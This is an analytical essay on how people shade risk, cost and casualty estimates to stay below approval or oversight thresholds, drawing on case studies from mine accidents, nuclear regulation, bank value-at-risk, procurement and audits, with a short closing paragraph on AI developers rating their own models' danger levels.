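Yang, Krul and Sims (2022), in *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups*, gathered 180 cases of concealment that had come to light, using official reports, court judgments and the press. In 153 of them, someone tried to hide the accident completely. In the other 27, someone admitted to the accident but understated the deaths. These 27 accidents killed an average of 13.3 people, compared with 4.5 in the accidents someone tried to hide completely, probably because it is hard to hide an accident when a dozen families have lost someone.

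All 27 false counts put the accident in too low a class, 25 of them by one class and two by two classes. Honest mistakes would often leave the class unchanged. For example, counting 15 bodies instead of 17 would not affect the investigation. However, these are only the cases that somebody exposed. A false count that changes the class is a more serious offence and a better news story, so it may be more likely to enter the records that Yang and colleagues searched.

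In two cases, the false death toll was the highest that would keep the accident in the lower class. A gas explosion in Lianyuan in 2017 killed ten people, but the report gave nine. An explosion at the state-owned Babao mine in 2013 killed 36 people, but the first report gave 29. Mining Monthly's *Chinese mine officials 'lied' about blast death toll* reported the provincial government's finding that the mine had deliberately left out seven deaths, which a whistle-blower revealed.

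The early reports from Babao also gave seven deaths in a second explosion at the same mine. Adding these to the 29 already reported would have brought the total to 36, so the accident stayed in the lower class only as long as officials treated the two explosions as separate accidents. Doing so may have been correct, but it shows that how officials define a single accident can affect its class as much as the number of deaths.

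Some reports went further below the threshold than they had to. After a 2005 explosion killed 36 people at the Jiajiabao mine, the owner moved 17 bodies to neighbouring Inner Mongolia and reported 19 deaths. In the earlier model of shading, larger lies carry larger penalties, so an estimator never goes further below the threshold than she has to. But a mine owner who has already decided to move bodies in secret may see little difference between moving the seven needed to get below the threshold and moving seventeen.

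These cases are stronger evidence of deliberate shading than anything in the military record. A manager who hides bodies knows the true figure, so his low count can't be an honest error or a motivated judgement. Strictly speaking, he is falsifying a count rather than shading an estimate, but he does it to keep the matter from a more senior authority.

The supposed checks on him are also weak. Yang and colleagues found that local authorities had clearly taken part in 30 of the 180 cover-ups, including four of the five accidents with 30 or more deaths. Officials who supervise a mine may be in trouble themselves if people learn what happened there. In one later case in Liaoning province, four officials under investigation had been responsible for approvals and safety supervision at the mine, according to the South China Morning Post's *China pledges ‘crackdown on cover-ups’ after recent deadly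 mining disaster*.

Families sometimes kept quiet as well. After an accident at the Baiyun mine killed three workers in 2013, the owner offered their families 1.3 million yuan for each man. He paid one million at once and promised the rest in instalments if the accident stayed secret for five months. The families said that the men had died of a stomach disease. The third death would have moved the investigation from the county to the prefecture, but the owner was hiding the whole accident and may not have cared which of them investigated.

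### Is there bunching below the class boundaries?

A list of exposed cover-ups can't show how common cover-ups are. To estimate this, we would want to count all reported accidents by number of deaths and see whether more than expected had 2, 9 or 29. Nobody appears to have published a full test of this kind.

Liu came closest, by checking accidents that killed two or three people between 2000 and 2005. The classes in the 2007 regulation did not yet exist, but from 2004 a separate cap applied to accidents with three or more deaths. If officials had responded to the cap by recording three deaths as two, accidents with two deaths should have become more common. Instead the estimates for both fell, though the one for two deaths became too imprecise to trust once Liu allowed for lasting differences between provinces.

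The data may not be good enough to show bunching even if it occurred. Liu's averages imply about 2,500 accidents with three deaths and fewer than 1,000 with two, but three-death accidents are unlikely to have been more common. Smaller accidents may have been less likely to reach a national database, in which case the records are least complete where an analyst would look for bunching.

The boundaries can still help to interpret a single correction. After a disaster at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi province in May 2026, the state broadcaster reported 90 deaths. Fortune (2026) reported that local authorities then lowered the toll to 82, with two people still missing, and blamed the chaos at the scene. Both figures are far above the 30 deaths that bring in the State Council, so the correction could not have prevented its involvement. An honest miscount is a more natural explanation than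 an attempt to avoid a higher class.

### The estimated risk of a reactor accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies thresholds to a forecast of harm. When its inspectors find a fault at a nuclear power plant, such as a backup pump that would not have started, the NRC uses a *significance determination process* to decide how seriously to take it. Analysts estimate how much the fault added to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The result gives the finding a colour:

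| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | Colour |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Green |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | White |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Yellow |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | Red |

After a green finding, the company fixes the fault and the NRC continues its normal inspections. A white finding brings an extra inspection. Yellow and red findings bring more demanding inspections and involve more senior NRC officials. This is a form of escalation, but of oversight rather than of a request for permission.

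The estimate depends heavily on how long the fault lasted. Suppose a broken pump raises the chance of core damage by 12 in a million for each year it stays broken. If it was broken for 30 days, the increase is just under 1 in a million and the finding is green. At 31 days, the increase is just over that and the finding is white.

Often nobody knows when the pump broke. If it passed a test 60 days before the inspectors found the fault, analysts may assume that it failed halfway through, which gives 30 days and a green finding. If an engineer then finds a crack that must date from soon after the test, the period doubles, which raises the estimated increase in risk to about 2 in a million and makes the finding white. The company might reply that its operators would have had an even chance of starting the pump by hand in an emergency. If the NRC accepts this, the estimate halves and the finding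 is green again, though everyone involved may have argued sincerely.

The NRC makes its own estimate, so the company, unlike the commander's analyst, doesn't have the final say. If the NRC's first result is worse than green, the company may present its own figure at a conference or in writing before the NRC decides. In 2013, a generator part weighing about 500 tons fell while being removed at Arkansas Nuclear One. The NRC's preliminary finding for one reactor was red, but after hearing from the company, it issued a final finding of yellow.

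That revision may well have been correct, since the company knows its plant better than anyone. But a company has no reason to ask for a conference to argue that a green finding should be white, so it is mainly high estimates that get a second look. Of the five explanations, selective re-estimation fits this process best, but that judgement is based only on how the process works. Testing it would require the preliminary and final estimates for many findings, including the green ones.

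A large number of green findings would be weak evidence that risks are being underestimated, because most faults at a nuclear plant are minor. As with space launches, outcomes are little help in checking the estimates. If each of the 90 or so US power reactors carried an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of core damage a year, ten times the threshold for a white finding, that extra risk would damage a core somewhere in the country about once every thousand years on average.

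### White House review of regulations

US regulations that reach a $100 million threshold need review by OIRA, a White House office, and a full analysis of their costs and benefits. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, but President Trump restored the old figure in January 2025 by revoking Biden's order.

OIRA can still review a rule with a low estimated effect if the rule raises novel issues or conflicts with another agency's plans. An agency that estimates a controversial rule's effect at $95 million may avoid the full analysis but still face review.

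OIRA also learns of rules below the threshold. Agencies send it a list of the rules they are planning and say which ones they think need review, and OIRA can disagree. Unlike a general, who normally doesn't hear of strikes below his threshold, an OIRA official can see that a rule exists and ask why its estimated effect is so small.

In *Agency Self-Insulation under Presidential Review* (2013), the legal scholar Jennifer Nou argued that agencies can also resist review by making their policies harder for the White House to examine and reverse. An agency might issue guidance instead of a formal rule, or deal with a problem through individual cases. It might also vary the quality of its cost-benefit analysis, choose its timing carefully, or build support among outside groups and other parts of government, so that stopping the policy would hurt a president politically.

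Most of these methods don't change the estimate. An agency that issues guidance instead of a rule relabels its policy, much as a strike cell does when it calls an attack self-defence. An agency could also split a rule with an effect of $150 million into two $75 million rules. Splitting and relabelling are therefore the most likely explanations for policies that escape review. But Nou argues only that agencies have the means and motive to do these things, not that they do them often. Guidance is sometimes the right tool, because it is quicker to issue and easier to change.

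The temporary move to $200 million could help test whether agencies also lower their estimates to avoid OIRA review. If they do, the cluster of estimates just below $100 million should have shrunk while the higher threshold was in force and grown again after January 2025. The bank study of loan officers used a change in the cut-off in the same way. But the higher threshold lasted less than two years, and few rules have effects near $100 million. The Congressional Review Act, which delays major rules while Congress considers them, also kept its own $100 million threshold throughout, so agencies still had some reason to stay below it.

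## Risk limits and approval limits in finance

Banks limit how much their traders may put at risk, and a trader who wants to exceed a limit needs permission from someone more senior. Many of these limits apply to a forecast of losses, and the people whose trading depends on the forecast often have some influence over it. They face much the same temptation to estimate low as a commander with an approval threshold, although the harm is financial and falls mainly on the bank.

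### How a risk limit works

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects a set of positions to exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in 20. If a desk has a one-day VaR of $10 million at that level, it should lose more than $10 million on 12 or 13 of the roughly 250 trading days in a year.

To calculate VaR, a bank commonly takes its present positions, works out what they would have gained or lost on each day of some past period, and finds the loss that only the worst 5% of days exceeded. An analyst has to choose the period and decide how to treat instruments that rarely trade, so two competent analysts can easily get different answers for the same portfolio.

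A large bank sets VaR limits for desks, divisions and the whole bank. When VaR exceeds a limit, risk staff notify the executives who approved it. The traders must then reduce their positions unless those executives grant a temporary increase. Traders can also get back under the limit if the bank adopts a new method that gives a lower VaR for the same positions.

### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

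All of this happened at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which had the bank's emails and internal records. A management task force at the bank published its own review in January 2013.

The Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank wanted the portfolio to tie up less capital, but selling positions would have been expensive, so the traders added new ones that they hoped would offset the old. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

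In mid-January the CIO exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million, which pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and other senior executives received notices of the breach. A week later Dimon and the chief risk officer agreed to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Dimon was also told, in the email requesting his approval, that the CIO had an improved VaR model, which the bank expected to start using by then.

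The new model took effect at the end of January and cut the CIO's VaR from $132 million to $66 million overnight. The CIO had been well over its limit and was now about 30% below it, without having sold anything.

The CIO had other limits, such as one on how much it could lose if the market's view of default risk changed slightly. From January to April it breached its limits more than 330 times. According to the subcommittee, the bank mostly ignored these breaches or ended them by raising the limit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised the bank, received regular reports showing many of the breaches but did not follow up on them.

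In early April the press reported that a JPMorgan trader in London had taken positions large enough to move the market. On 10 April the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO) estimated its loss for the day at $6 million, and 90 minutes later raised the estimate to about $400 million. On 13 April the bank published its first-quarter results, in which it reported an average value-at-risk (VaR) of $67 million for the CIO.

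GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reported that these results did not reveal the change of method, and that investors couldn't have worked it out from the previous year's figure, which was $60 million under both methods. The bank later used the old method to restate the first-quarter figure as $129 million.

On 10 May the bank disclosed that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) put the eventual loss at nearly $6 billion in its later order against the bank. The subcommittee put the loss through the end of the year at $6.2 billion.

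### What was wrong with the model

The task force found that the new model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that staff had to copy data between them by hand. It also found a mistake in the formula for measuring how much a rate had changed. The spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average.

Suppose a rate rises from 4% to 6%. Dividing the 2-point change by the average of the two rates, 5%, gives a move of 40%. The spreadsheet divided by their sum, 10%, so it would have shown a move of 20%. This mistake halved every movement it affected, which made the portfolio look safer.

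The task force thought this mistake had probably lowered the VaR, but couldn't tell by how much or whether it affected every instrument. The mistake may not explain the whole reduction, even though the new model also halved the VaR. If the mistake had halved everything, the VaR for early 2011 should have fallen too, unless credit derivatives contributed little to it at the time.

The task force was not independent, because it consisted of the bank's own managers. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force's views on Dimon's responsibility matched what Dimon had already concluded about himself. This is a good reason to distrust what it said about senior executives, but a weaker reason to doubt its account of the spreadsheet, which embarrassed the bank. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) had already called the CIO's "judgment, execution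 and escalation" poor. JPMorgan Chase told investors that many of the changes its regulators ordered in January 2013 were consistent with those the task force had recommended.

### Pressure or honest error?

There is good evidence that people wanted a lower figure. The task force found that a trader had asked for the new model because he thought the old one overstated the portfolio's risk. The employee who built it had never developed a VaR model before. CIO staff pressed the bank's model reviewers to finish quickly because the office was over its limit. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result and may have been more willing to overlook flaws. They approved the model after only limited tests against past results.

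None of this shows that anyone got the formula wrong on purpose. Dividing by a sum instead of an average is an ordinary mistake, and someone rigging the figure could have chosen a more defensible assumption. Work on the model had begun in 2011, before the January breach, and the trader may have sincerely believed that the old model was too cautious.

He was wrong about that, at least for the weeks that followed. The loss on 10 April was about six times the average VaR under the new model and about three times the average under the old one. Any model based on ordinary past price movements would have been unreliable for a position so large that other traders could see it and bet against it.

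The most plausible explanation is that the mistake was honest and went uncorrected because people welcomed a lower figure. If the new model had doubled the VaR to $264 million, the traders would have demanded an explanation immediately. Instead it halved the VaR, and however much of that drop came from the mistake, the people best placed to find it had little reason to look. This was selective re-estimation on a large scale, because the office replaced a method that gave high figures and accepted the first replacement that gave low ones.

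The CIO was just as selective about a second forecast. In March, another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year in very bad conditions. The CIO's chief risk officer for market risk wrote that the results looked like garbage. The estimate turned out to be very close to the actual loss, perhaps partly by luck.

The evidence of deliberate misreporting is stronger for the portfolio's value than for its VaR. Many credit derivatives trade too rarely to have a single market price, so traders estimate their value from the range of prices that dealers quote. The CIO had normally used the middle of the range. As losses grew, the traders began to choose values nearer the favourable end. One of them evidently knew that these values differed from the midpoints, because he or she kept a spreadsheet of the difference, which reached $432 million by the middle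 of March. The bank later reduced its first-quarter income by $660 million before tax.

Prosecutors charged two of the traders in 2013 but dropped the cases in 2017, so no jury decided whether they had broken the law. The traders could argue that every value they reported was within the range of quoted prices. Similarly, an analyst who chooses the lowest defensible number of residents for an apartment building could argue that the number is within the range of reasonable estimates.

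### Do banks understate risk when capital is short?

Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with their owners' money, called equity capital, so that losses don't fall on depositors. Under the international Basel rules, a bank whose trading looks riskier needs more equity capital. Large banks could use their own VaR models to calculate how much they needed, so a bank that was short of capital could meet the requirement more easily by reporting a lower VaR.

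Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, looked for underreporting in data from banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. They counted *violations*, days on which a bank's trading loss exceeded the VaR it had reported. When a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more violations in the next quarter. In the paper's first draft (2014), they estimated that violations tripled when capital fell by one standard deviation.

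A modest understatement of VaR could triple a bank's violations. The Basel rules set VaR at the loss that a bank should exceed on only one day in 100, so a bank that reports it accurately will have about 2.5 violations a year. If a bank's gains and losses are normally distributed and it reports a VaR one-fifth too low, it will have about eight.

At least part of the pattern has an innocent explanation. Banks often lose capital when markets become turbulent, and a VaR model based on calmer months will then underestimate risk even if the bank uses it honestly. Begley and colleagues found that underreporting was worst when the whole financial system was under stress, but either cheating by banks short of capital or outdated models would produce that result. A bank in trouble may also gamble on trades that usually pay a little and occasionally lose a lot, a kind of risk that VaR measures badly.

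To separate deliberate underreporting from these alternatives, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly. Market turbulence would not be expected to change at that point, but the banks' behaviour did, which supports the view that they were trying to save capital. This evidence is indirect because it shows a pattern across many banks, not what anyone at a particular bank intended.

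The rules do penalise violations. In their basic form, they set a bank's capital requirement at three times its VaR and raised the multiplier in steps once the bank had five violations in a year, to a maximum of four at ten or more.

| VaR reported, as a share of the true figure | Expected violations a year | Multiplier | Capital required, in multiples of true VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 3 | 3.0 |
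| 80% | about 8 | 3.75 | 3.0 |
| 50% | about 30 | 4 | 2.0 |

On these assumptions, a bank that understates its VaR by a fifth gains nothing once the penalty applies. One that understates it by half needs a third less capital than an honest bank, because the multiplier stops rising after ten violations. The multiplier therefore deters small understatements better than large ones, the opposite of the penalty in the earlier model of shading. Supervisors are also supposed to make a bank with ten or more violations improve its model, which is probably what stops it from reporting half its risk for long. Even so, a bank in trouble may understate its risk just to use the capital until the violations accumulate.

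The Basel Committee later revised the rules to base capital on *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, instead of VaR. This makes it harder to hide rare, very large losses. But the bank can still calculate the figure itself, and supervisors still check its model by counting how often losses exceed VaR.

In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) compared banks more directly by studying large loans shared by several banks, each of which estimates the risk of the same borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk estimates for the same loans. Turbulent markets can't easily explain this, because all the lenders face the same market and the same borrower.

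Plosser and Santos found the same result after allowing for lasting differences between banks, such as the possibility that some are always more optimistic and also choose to hold less capital. An individual bank's risk estimates therefore seem to fall as its own capital does. This could still reflect motivated judgement instead of deliberate shading, since a bank may sincerely become more hopeful about borrowers when it most needs them to repay, but the bank would be just as short of capital.

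### Loan officers and the same temptation

Bank employees can also understate risk when reporting to their own employer. Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied loan officers who did this by changing applicants' data until the computer rated the applicants good enough.

The loan officers couldn't change the rating model, but JPMorgan's traders could ask for a new one. An officer who leaves a customer's debts out of an application affects one loan of a few thousand euros. If a trading desk obtains a more lenient model, it lowers the risk estimate for every position it holds, and can keep doing so without entering anything false. An organisation that checks inputs carefully but lets staff with a stake in the result choose the method may therefore catch the smaller problem and miss the larger one.

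The two cases also differ in what people knew. An officer who keeps changing a customer's recorded debts until the loan passes must realise that some of the figures are wrong, whereas most of the people who used JPMorgan's new VaR probably did not know that the formula contained a mistake.

### Contracts just below the limit

Public procurement is the clearest measured case of bunching below a limit on officials' authority. Governments commonly let officials choose suppliers fairly freely for small contracts but require open competition for large ones. The rule usually applies to the contract's anticipated value, which the official estimates before inviting bids. The official knows the limit when making this estimate and may already have a supplier in mind.

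Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a 2006 Czech reform that introduced limits of this kind. Below the limits, officials could choose which firms to invite to bid. They compared the anticipated values of contracts before and after the reform, and found that contracts began to bunch just below the new limits. Round numbers and the natural size of building projects are unlikely to explain the bunching, because they would have caused it before the reform as well.

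The bunching alone doesn't show that officials did anything wrong. An official might have shrunk a road project slightly to avoid months of paperwork, much as a commander might choose a smaller bomb. She might also have split one job into two, or recorded a value she expected the final price to exceed.

Palguta and Pertold also looked at who won the contracts. At the time, Czech companies could issue shares that belonged to whoever physically held them, which hid the owners from outsiders. Contracts that officials had apparently moved below the limits were about three times as likely to go to firms that had issued such shares. An official who only wanted to save time would have no reason to prefer a supplier with hidden owners. The finding suggests that some officials used their discretion to favour particular firms, perhaps including their own or their friends', though it doesn't show which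 contracts were corrupt.

Discretion has led to worse results in some countries but not in others. In Hungary, where officials also manipulated contract values after a similar reform, the economist Ferenc Szucs found that greater discretion led to higher prices and less productive contractors. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo studied public works in Italy and found that discretion made the same firms more likely to win repeatedly, but did not make the work slower or more expensive. An official may return to a firm because it bribes her or because it did a good job last time. A limit that forces her to hold an open competition helps if she is being bribed, but may make it harder for her to rehire a firm that did good work.

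Officials responded to the limit on contract value by changing their forecasts or the projects themselves, as the case for shading predicts. That finding applies to approval thresholds, but the size of the response doesn't, because an official who can steer money to a friend has a stronger motive than most people who estimate harm. A contract's value also isn't a measure of harm, since a €2 million hospital wing does more good than a €1 million one, and the public loses only if officials waste or steal the money. Crossing the contract limit brings open competition rather than a decision by a more senior official.

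### Why the evidence is better than in war

Financial forecasts are easier to check because their outcomes are known soon, are measured in money, and have to be recorded. A bank compares its VaR with its actual result every trading day, which gives about 250 comparisons a year. Suppose supervisors investigate any bank whose losses exceed its VaR on five or more days in a year. If the days are independent and losses are normally distributed, they will catch a bank that understates its VaR by a fifth nearly nine times in ten, but they will also investigate about one in nine banks that report VaR accurately.

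A military analyst would need far longer, because the earlier example required about 225 comparable strikes to detect an average excess of two deaths. A unit that plans three large strikes a year would take 75 years to reach that number, and somebody would have to count the dead correctly after each strike. A loan's outcome takes longer to appear than a trading result, but Berg and colleagues could follow thousands of loans for a year and see which borrowers had defaulted.

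Financial records have gaps too. A portfolio can lose a little less than its VaR every day for years and then collapse, so a clean record doesn't prove that the forecast was sound. When positions rarely trade, the daily result is also an estimate. JPMorgan's traders helped set the values used to calculate their own losses, and the SEC found that the bank's control over these valuations was ineffective. A trader in that position can understate both the forecast and the outcome, and the two will then agree.

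However, a trade has another party who gains when the bank loses. The firms on the other side of JPMorgan's trades had their own valuations and disputed the bank's, because the valuations determined how much collateral each side owed. By April the disputed amount had reached about $690 million. People living near a military target have at least as much reason to challenge an estimate of harm, but they normally learn about the strike only when it happens.

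## Having someone else make the estimate

If no outsider can challenge a proposer's figure in time, an organisation that distrusts the figure has to find someone else to check it. The usual remedy is an *independent estimate*, a figure from someone who gains nothing if the action goes ahead and whom its supporters don't choose or pay.

### What makes an estimator independent

An organisation may call an estimator independent because she works for a different firm or reports to a different boss. That says little about her incentives. Five questions tell us more:

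- Who chooses her?
- Who pays her?
- Who supplies her data?
- Who can overrule her figure?
- Does anyone check her record?

An arrangement can get four of these right and still produce low figures.

| The one weak part | How the figure can still come out low |
|---|---|
| The proposer chooses the estimator | He picks someone whose figures usually run low, even though a central fund pays her |
| The proposer pays her | He delays the fee until an estimator he didn't choose "rechecks" her figure |
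| The proposer supplies the data | He gives her an old census that leaves out the second family |
| The proposer can overrule her | He reads her estimate of 33 and records his own estimate of 29 |
| Nobody checks her record | She skips the work and writes down a figure that will cause no trouble |

Letting the proposer choose the estimator can lower the figure even if every estimator is honest. A commander who can ask three honest estimators for drafts and then pick the one with the lowest figure gains as much as he would if one estimator tried three times.

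Checking an estimator's record matters even when nobody pressures her. If she has no stake in the strike, she has no reason to distort her estimate, but she may also have no reason to work hard on it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these questions comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. They reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

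Starting in 1996, Gujarat's High Court required factories in the state that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and send their report to the plant and the regulator.

The court had included some safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors evidently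 weren't taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, in unannounced visits usually within a couple of weeks.
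- In the second year, they tied the auditor's pay to how closely the readings matched these *back-checks*. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare two measurements of the same pollutant at the same plant.

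For particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. These are the readings from plants in the old system:

| Particulate reading | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were inventing figures. If their figures had clustered just below the limit because plants were saving money by cleaning up only as much as the law required, the back-checks would have clustered there too. The back-checks were spread widely, and most were over the limit.

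Some of the false figures made plants look much dirtier than they were, probably because an auditor who hadn't measured anything found it easiest to write down a figure just under the limit. Auditors who wanted to please a client also reported figures just under the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80%. For particulates, the share of readings just under the limit fell from 73% to 39%. The back-checks found that the true share was 14%, so some auditors were still making up figures.

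In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. For one common measure of water pollution, that difference would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. The fall was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution.

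The size of the effect is uncertain because part of it comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. But they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine, including the plants' past violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator rarely took strong action against small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found one above ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if their pollution was reported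 honestly. Better estimates may likewise do little to reduce casualties if the general who receives them approves every strike.

The reform also left two weaknesses in place. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly just for the day. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants in the reformed group submitted no audit, a similar share to that in the old system. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but others risked a penalty.

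### Why the trial can't say which change worked

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, and there were too few plants to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues argued that the parts needed each other:

- If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants would look for lenient ones.
- If auditors earned more but nobody checked their readings, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant.
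- If the colleges checked readings but plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.
- If the regulator assigned auditors but let the fee fall below the cost of the work, auditors would still skip measurements.

This is sensible reasoning about incentives, but the trial didn't test it.

Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the accuracy bonus began. The bonus may well have made auditors more truthful. But the researchers also used the first year's readings to show each auditor how they would score accuracy, and an auditor who sees his own errors may become more careful even without a bonus.

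There is also tentative evidence that the checks themselves improved accuracy. In the old system, auditors reported more accurately at other plants if one of their clients had recently been back-checked, although nothing about their pay had changed.

These results support independent estimation in general, but a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. An engineer can go back to the same chimney ten days later and measure again. Before a strike, the only check on an estimate of 29 deaths is another estimate, and if the second one is 33, nobody knows which is closer. A second estimator could still notice that the first had left out a building, but she couldn't correct errors in a population table they both used.

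### Loan officers who expect a successor

An organisation that can't afford a separate estimator for every case can arrange for someone else to take over the file later. *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) studied a commercial bank that routinely reassigned its loan officers to different borrowers. When officers expected to hand over a borrower, their reports were more accurate and contained more bad news about repayment. The bank's lending decisions also became more sensitive to their reports.

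Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini found in their 2008 working paper, *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, that loan officers kept quiet about bad news that reflected poorly on their own ability. An officer who has vouched for a borrower looks bad if he later reports that the borrower is in trouble, but he looks worse if his successor reports it first.

These officers were protecting their reputations, whereas the officers in Berg and colleagues' study changed figures to get loans approved. An engineer who rated a valve as a medium hazard last year might also be reluctant to raise the rating, even if she gains nothing from keeping the plant running, because doing so would suggest that she was wrong. If she knows that a colleague will inspect the valve next spring, she has more reason to correct the rating herself.

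This kind of rotation changes only whether someone checks the estimator's work. The bank still chose and paid its officers, and they still gathered their own information. Rotation also suits lasting hazards, because a successor can inspect a valve again but can't take over a strike that has already happened.

Rotation can also backfire. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) argued that it works best when the information is verifiable. If a loan goes bad and the file contains mostly personal impressions, managers can't tell whether the first officer or her successor is to blame, so both may neglect the loan. Similarly, a new analyst can find a missing house on a satellite image, but she may be unable to tell whether her predecessor was right to distrust an informant.

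### Independent cost estimates at the Pentagon

Since 1972, the Pentagon has been getting independent estimates of what its weapons will cost. The Army, Navy and Air Force have a reason to estimate cost low that is similar to the reason for estimating harm low, since a cheaper weapon is easier to get approved. By law, the official who approves a major weapons programme must consider an estimate from an organisation outside the control of the service developing it.

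The policy may have reduced cost overruns. Procurement costs exceeded the approved figure by an average of 30% for programmes that began full development in 1970–1973, and by 16% for those that began it in 1974–1983. But the first group contained only 15 programmes. McNicol, Tyson and colleagues (2005) also pointed out in *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems* that the improvement might have come from the new review process rather than from the estimates themselves.

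They tried to measure accuracy directly by comparing both estimates with later costs. They began with 63 programmes but found both estimates and the other data they needed for only 25. They called an estimate acceptable if the cost came within 25% of it, after adjusting for inflation and for changes in what the service bought.

In 17 of the 25 programmes, the independent estimate was within 10% of the service's, so McNicol and colleagues gave both the same score. They rated 14 of these pairs acceptable, two too low and one too high. Even this record is weaker than it looks, because four of the 14 programmes overran by more than 25%, and the researchers attributed those overruns mainly to causes other than the estimate.

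In the other eight programmes, the independent estimate was more than 10% higher:

| Estimate | Too low | Acceptable | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service's own | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The independent estimates seem much better here, but all four of their "acceptable" scores are judgement calls. The researchers couldn't calculate a usable cost figure for those programmes, so they gave the independent estimators credit for correctly identifying a major flaw in the service's estimate. Of the four programmes they could score numerically, the independent estimate did better in two and the service's in two.

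The direction of the disagreements is more informative. The independent estimate was more than 10% above the service's in eight programmes and never more than about 2% below it, which fits the idea that the services estimated low. But the independent office's main job was to catch optimistic estimates, so its staff may have been inclined to find them.

The independent estimators also had little power. Officials used the service's figure unless someone objected, and even among the eight disputed programmes they funded five entirely on that figure and only one entirely on the independent estimate, which was nearly double the service's. That programme still overran the higher figure by 20 to 25%. Opponents of such decisions argue that a generous budget is self-fulfilling because the programme will find ways to spend it, but McNicol and colleagues found no sign that this one had been given too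 much.

Judged by the five questions, the Pentagon's estimators were independent mainly in who chose and paid them. They relied on other people's assumptions about the technology and the programme, and had little or no say in those assumptions. Their record also went largely unexamined. The Pentagon had been using their estimates for more than three decades, but McNicol and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to assess the accuracy of a sample of them.

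The system has since become more formal. According to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university, a central office called Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation now conducts or approves an independent estimate for every major programme. Costs still rise, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* cites a 2023 review by government auditors in which 14 of 35 selected programmes accounted for $50 billion of projected increases. Costs might have risen further without the independent estimates, so these increases don't show that the estimates are useless.

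### AI developers as their own estimators

AI companies test their own models against danger thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. A developer is therefore both proposer and estimator, and has a reason to find its models safe. Even so, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk for cyberattacks as a precaution in February 2026, and in August it said it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model would reach the critical level. Such findings protect a company from blame and may advertise its product as powerful, but they also bring restrictions.

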